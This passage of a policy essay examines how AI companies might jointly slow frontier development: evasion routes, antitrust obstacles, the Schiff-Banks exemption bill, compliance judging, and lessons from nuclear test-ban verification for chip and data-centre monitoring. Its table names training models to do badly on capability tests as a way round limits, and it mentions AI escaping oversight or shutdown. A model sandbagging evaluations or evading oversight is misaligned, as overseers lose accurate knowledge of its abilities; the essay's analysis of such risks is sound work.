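| What the limit covers | How a company could get round it | What a judge would need to see |
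|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Rely on reinforcement learning, or make the model look worse at prediction | The pretrained model, its training code and its data |
| Compute | Find more efficient methods | Chips, and records of what they did |
| Capability of finished models | Train models to do badly on tests | All finished models, including those used only internally |
| Use of new models in research | Label work on capabilities as safety research | Internal records of what each model worked on |

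Most such limits also let unused progress build up, which Larsen and colleagues call an "overhang". Under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods they could not yet use. A company that left the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could use them all at once. A company that had moved its chips to safety research could move them back, and one observing a waiting period would already have the new model. The response window would therefore shrink as the companies held back for longer.

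Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better training methods. That would reduce the overhang, but inspectors find this kind of limit the hardest to check.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, usually harm their customers, who would get more for their money if the companies competed.

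The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services sued on behalf of all the companies' paying customers in the United States. They allege that an illegal agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also cite the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

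The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives publicly favoured a slower pace but did not say what that pace should be, so they had agreed on very little. A working joint limit would be much easier to attack in court because it would have a precise threshold, inspections and perhaps penalties.

The members of a price-fixing cartel also face a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by secretly undercutting the others. A cartel lasts only if its members can detect and punish cheating, and antitrust law is meant to stop them from doing so. A joint limit among AI companies would need the same features to be credible, but these features would also make it look most like a cartel.

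Companies might try to avoid the problem by adopting the same limit separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as something developers could do individually. Courts generally allow rivals to behave alike if each has made its own decision. But a company that holds back only because the others have promised to do the same is not really deciding alone, and a promise it makes independently is another parallel pledge.

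The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but customers could still sue. In September, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

### What the Schiff-Banks bill would exempt

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill with a suitable exemption in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. They presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), emphasises sharing information about threats and does not mention delays to training.

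The text goes further and would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The listed risks include AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in ways that could cause such a loss of control. A joint limit on automated AI research would probably qualify, but a slowdown meant to protect jobs or give the public time to adapt would not.

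The protection is limited. Customers could still sue, and the companies would then have to prove that they acted in good faith and that other motives played at most an insubstantial part. Plaintiffs would search the companies' emails for signs that executives welcomed a cheaper, less frantic race. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall security risk.

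Two details of the bill could cause problems. The senators' announcement says that it explicitly prohibits price-fixing and dividing up markets, but that clause applies only to the part of the bill about sharing information. The main limit on an agreement to delay AI would be the requirement of an exclusive purpose. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn what the companies had agreed to unless they published it. That would be a mistake for a limit that depends on public trust, although secrecy makes sense for a warning about a security flaw.

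The bill also provides no penalty for a company that breaks an agreement. The companies would have to write a penalty into a contract, and it is unclear how far the exemption would cover it. For example, if they jointly refused to supply computing power to a company that broke the agreement, that might count as an illegal boycott.

### Whether safety is a cover for collusion

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their own position. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration responded by accusing them of trying to keep competitors out.

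A limit on the most capable models would at first hold back the leader more than newcomers. Suppose it stopped development at a log-perplexity of 0.75, which the leader had already reached, while a newcomer was still at 0.85. The leader would have to wait while the newcomer caught up. Amodei's proposed law would likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The charge that a joint limit serves the established companies' own interests is more convincing once a newcomer reaches the limit. The newcomer could not use a better idea to overtake them, and it might find their safety requirements too expensive to meet. The established companies would also save money if they all slowed down, whether or not anyone was safer. They could reduce this suspicion somewhat by publishing the limit, letting outsiders write the requirements, and keeping prices and customers out of the talks.

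The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, makes a different objection. He argues that "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies should not control AI safety. This objection is compatible with a limit set by law. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate them.

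### Who would judge

The companies understand the technology best and could start checking compliance soonest. But each would gain from finding that a rival had broken the limit, because the finding would free the company to race. To investigate, the companies would have to examine one another's training code. That code is valuable to competitors, and sharing it would strengthen any antitrust case against the companies.

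**An independent body** could test every company's models on the same secret text and announce only whether each was within the limit. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit provided a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. That body would need access that no company could withdraw, and funding from someone other than the company it was examining. It might still struggle to decide whether a company was within the limit. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and the company's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. The body would therefore need an agreed rule for doubtful cases, such as requiring a company to wait until it can show that it is within the limit.

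An independent body, like the nuclear industry's inspectors, would have little power unless someone acted on its findings. Each company could put up a large deposit that it would lose if it cheated, but nobody could make a developer join.

**A government** could pass a law that binds every company in its territory, including those that refused to sign an agreement. The law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws. Those state laws would matter if a president enforced the federal law weakly.

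The current president is unlikely to seek such a law. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration wants AI companies to regulate themselves, but it has attacked the exemption that would let them do so together. Congress could pass the Schiff-Banks bill without creating a regulator, and an independent body could then judge an agreement the companies made by contract. If Congress passes neither the bill nor a law like Amodei's, companies can still publish comparable measurements and slow down individually. However, a company that slows down will have no assurance that its rivals will follow.

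## Why the means of commitment must be built early

Rivals cannot get that assurance just by signing a document. Somebody has to build the equipment, found the institutions, pass the laws and train the people needed to check and enforce a promise. Most of this commitment infrastructure does not yet exist for AI. The argument for building it before anyone has agreed to anything has three premises:

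1. Governments may suddenly want an agreement, for example after a disaster.
2. The means of checking one take years to build.
3. Without them, the parties must trust each other blindly or keep racing.

Political will has appeared suddenly before. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which both led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Governments in a hurry may also choose badly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warned in August 2026 that a backlash against AI could produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

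The third premise is too strong, because parties that cannot check everything can still ban what they can check. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear tests in 1963, though they gave up a much better treaty in doing so.

### The test ban and the earthquake problem

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Public alarm about fallout pushed both superpowers towards a ban on testing. In July and August 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They agreed that tests in the air or under water would be easy to detect. Tests underground were harder because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and the experts had data from only one underground test.

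According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the experts hoped to recognise explosions by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, whereas an earthquake first moves the ground down at some stations. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to an explosion of 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT) or more.

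New American data soon cast doubt on the plan. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. The true number turned out to be about zero. The mistake mattered because every unexplained tremor was a reason to demand an inspection. By 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three.

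### What Project Vela achieved

In 1959 an American panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research. Until then, basic seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Defense Department began Project Vela that September. According to Bates's *Vela Uniform*, spending on the project's underground part soon rose from $10 million to about $66 million a year. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million.

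Vela paid for about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. By 1962, better data had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above the proposed treaty threshold from 100 a year to about 40. After the Cuban Missile Crisis that October, the United States lowered its demand to 8–10 inspections a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three.

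In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow took ten days to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty required no inspections, because each side expected to detect the banned tests with its own equipment. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Seismologists were already finding a better way to identify explosions. An underground explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar strength. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

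An earlier start might have produced a full ban, though these dates make that seem more likely than it was. Seismologists learned much of what they needed from recordings of underground explosions, and there were few of those before 1963. A full ban also lacked support in the US Senate, and the American military chiefs backed even the partial treaty only on condition that underground testing continued. Vela narrowed the dispute over inspections, but it could not make either government want to stop testing.

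### Twenty years of rehearsal

By the time monitoring was good enough, the political opportunity had gone. Governments briefly discussed a full ban on nuclear tests again in the late 1970s, but not seriously after that until 1994. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) describes what scientists did in the meantime. After an expert meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Their proposal led to the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 to design a worldwide monitoring system. American and Soviet scientists both took part, although there was no treaty for the system to verify.

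The group ran three global trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations exchanged brief summaries of the signals they had detected.
- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed.
- From 1995 to 2000, a prototype data centre in Arlington collected data from more than 200 facilities and trained analysts.

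Formal negotiations began in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's new organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, took over the prototype's software, and many of the scientists kept working on the system.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations: 170 that detect seismic waves, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that listen for low-frequency sound and 11 that listen under water, according to the National Research Council. Construction has taken nearly three decades, after two decades of preparation. By June 2025 the treaty's organisation had installed 301 stations (CTBTO, 2025). The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared (CTBTO, 2026).

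The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* notes that 178 states have ratified it, but nine others must still do so before it can take effect.

The test ban suggests a narrower role for technology than advocates of AI verification sometimes claim. In an August 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the host said of past arms control that "none of that was possible until we built the technology". Preparation did let negotiators finish a full test ban treaty in under three years once governments wanted one, but good verification technology had by then been available for about 25 years without leading to one.

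Commitments on AI are also harder to verify than limits on nuclear testing. A seismometer can detect an explosion from another continent without the tester's permission, whereas many checks on AI require access to data centres. AI developers also change their methods every year, while the physics of explosions stays the same.

### How long the tools for AI would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated lead times in 2024 for several of the tools an AI agreement might use.

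| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit data centres and count chips | Could start at once, given access |
| Equipment that recognises permitted work from a chip's activity | Under 2 years to develop, then months or years to mass-produce |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including time for them to make up most of the stock |
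| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| A data centre that rival states both trust | Possibly years of joint work |

Harack and colleagues similarly expect that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These are expert guesses, and nobody has yet built such a system at full scale. If work on new secure chips had started in earnest in December 2026, the chips would come to make up most of the stock at some point between late 2028 and late 2031.

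Money cannot remove all of the delay. Aarne and Petrie argue that security features designed for commercial customers are unlikely to be good enough for a treaty, partly because chip companies rush to release new products. Rival states might instead have to design a new device together and justify each choice to one another.

Trained people may be scarce too. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verification for AI agreements that about 40 people from companies, universities and other organisations attended. If an agreement needed 1,000 inspectors and each expert could train one newcomer a year, the number of experts would double every year, and it would take five years to get from 40 to more than 1,000.

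### Funding and law in late 2026

Baker and colleagues reported $4.1 million in grants for AI verification in 2024 and expected between $2 million and $10 million in 2025. In the early 1960s, when a dollar bought far more, Project Vela was spending $66 million a year on monitoring underground nuclear tests.

IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry that would set up test sites, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, only part of which would go to verification. Finally, IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This could give the two countries something like the Group of Scientific Experts.

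The US Congress has concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It could choose periodic inspections or signals that reveal a chip's location.

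Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection, and that the Act's deadlines are too slow for the pace of AI. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about inspections is sound. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), representatives of Nvidia, a chip designer and member of the association, had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track its chips.

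The Chip Security Act gained an important supporter on 3 December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on that week (Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Act was included in that text, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), but was not yet law.

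Even if the act passes, it will supply only a small part of what an agreement needs. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to chips made in China or help China check American data centres. Beijing would also have little reason to trust a tracking system under American control. The act could still push manufacturers to develop location technology and give officials practice keeping records of chips.

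### Why delay leaves more unsecured chips

If the world's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, and nobody retires any chips, it will quadruple in a year. A rule requiring security features on every new chip would then cover three quarters of all compute by the end of that year. The unsecured quarter would consist of all the chips that exist today, including those that trained today's best models.

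| When all new chips become secure | Unsecured compute left (today's total = 1) | Unsecured share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 25% |
| In 1 year | 4 | 25% |
| In 2 years | 16 | 25% |
| In 3 years | 64 | 25% |

The amount of unsecured compute quadruples with every year that governments wait. The share in the last column does not show this growth, because it stays the same however long they delay.

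Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the unsecured quarter could in a year do work that would take three times the world's total compute today.

If compute kept doubling, chips made before the rule would fall to about 6% of the stock after two years and under 2% after three. An agreement that stopped the growth of compute would also keep that share from shrinking. If the agreement took effect one year after the rule, a quarter of all compute would remain unsecured until owners replaced the older chips, added secure processors to them or let inspectors watch them.

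Building security into chips from the start is much cheaper than replacing them later. Aarne and Petrie use 5% and 10% as examples of how much security might add to a chip's cost. At $30,000 per chip, the price implied by the earlier estimate for replacing H100s, that would be $6–12 billion for 4 million chips, compared with $120 billion to replace them.

### When early building pays

Let *q* be the chance that the parties will need a verification system before a crash programme could deliver it. Let *L* be the expected loss that the system would then prevent, and *C* the extra cost of building it early. Early building pays if

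*qL* > *C*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will want an AI agreement in the next ten years and, if they do, a 50% chance that the opportunity will pass or a disaster will occur before a crash programme can build the means of commitment. The probability that they will want an agreement but a crash programme will be too late, *q*, is then 15%. If the agreement would reduce the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss from missing it, *L*, is $100 billion. Building early is therefore worth 15% of $100 billion, or $15 billion, far more than a cost of, say, $2 billion.

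These numbers make the test easy to pass because they are based on the assumptions that the system would work and that only its absence prevents an agreement. The test-ban treaty shows how doubtful the second assumption is. If there were only a 10% chance that both assumptions were true, building early would be worth $1.5 billion, less than it would cost.

Even then, research could be worth funding, because it costs less than a full system. Suppose $200 million of research would shorten a later crash programme enough to cut *q* from 15% to 10%. With the same 10% chance that the system would work and change the outcome, the research would be worth $500 million. This favours funding designs, trials and training now and deciding on the most expensive equipment later. Security features in new chips are an exception to deciding later, because the stock of unsecured chips grows while governments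 wait.

### Why rivals spend too little

A verification system benefits all the parties to an agreement, whoever pays for it. If a $2 billion system were worth $1.5 billion to each of two states, they would gain $1 billion together by building it, but neither would build it alone. With more parties, each receives a smaller share of the benefit and has more reason to wait for someone else to pay.

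Rivals have further reasons to put off developing verification equipment. If a state develops the equipment alone, its rival may refuse to trust that equipment. A developer that expects to win the race may prefer that no agreement be possible. Companies that make verification equipment will have few customers until governments or developers require it. Support can also fade while nobody needs the system. The Pentagon's research agency cut its annual budget for seismic research from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

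Project Vela avoided much of this problem because the United States wanted to monitor Soviet weapons tests with or without a treaty. Parts of a verification system for AI could also be useful without one. Location checks on chips help enforce export controls, and secure data centres protect companies from theft. Baker and colleagues add that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might be able to replace some export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

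States can also divide the work. More than 50 countries took part in the last of the test-ban trials by running stations, supplying data or providing staff, so no country had to build the whole system.

### Objections to building early

Equipment designed for today's data centres may become obsolete, especially if developers learn to spread training over many small sites. This is a good reason not to order a full set of devices now. Other investments last longer. In 1958, experts favoured a method of identifying nuclear explosions that proved unreliable, but the stations and trained seismologists were still useful when researchers found a better one. Likewise, a chip registry, a legal right of inspection, a team of inspectors or a law allowing companies to make safety agreements could outlast several generations of hardware.

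A government could use verification tools to spy on companies and citizens, or to control who may use AI, without signing an agreement. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest requiring joint approval before anyone disables chips, and limiting verification to the largest users of compute. Building the tools early leaves more time to design such limits, but a later government could remove them. This objection is strongest against hardware that can switch chips off remotely, and much weaker against counting chips in large data centres.

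A flawed system could give a country false confidence while its rival cheated. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until there has been substantial further research. But an untested system built in a crisis would be even more dangerous, so this risk is a stronger reason for early trials than for waiting.

Trials can also correct exaggerated fears. In 1959 an American physicist calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Project Vela later planned to try this with a small explosion, and expected the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, which suggested that such a secret test would be much harder than the theory implied. AI researchers could learn in the same way by paying skilled teams to try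 to evade the monitoring at a data centre.

If AI advances quickly, secure chips that take until 2031 may arrive too late. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. It also cites a simple forecast from METR that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks in AI research by 2032. If the earlier date is right, the slowest projects on the list will probably not help.

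If advanced AI arrives as soon as some forecasts suggest, inspectors, chip registries and whistleblower programmes could come first. Secure processors added to existing chips might be ready in a year or two. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would begin with an interim standard based on existing technology while it developed a better one. Slower projects would still be useful if the forecasts proved too early, or if a first agreement gave enough time to finish them.
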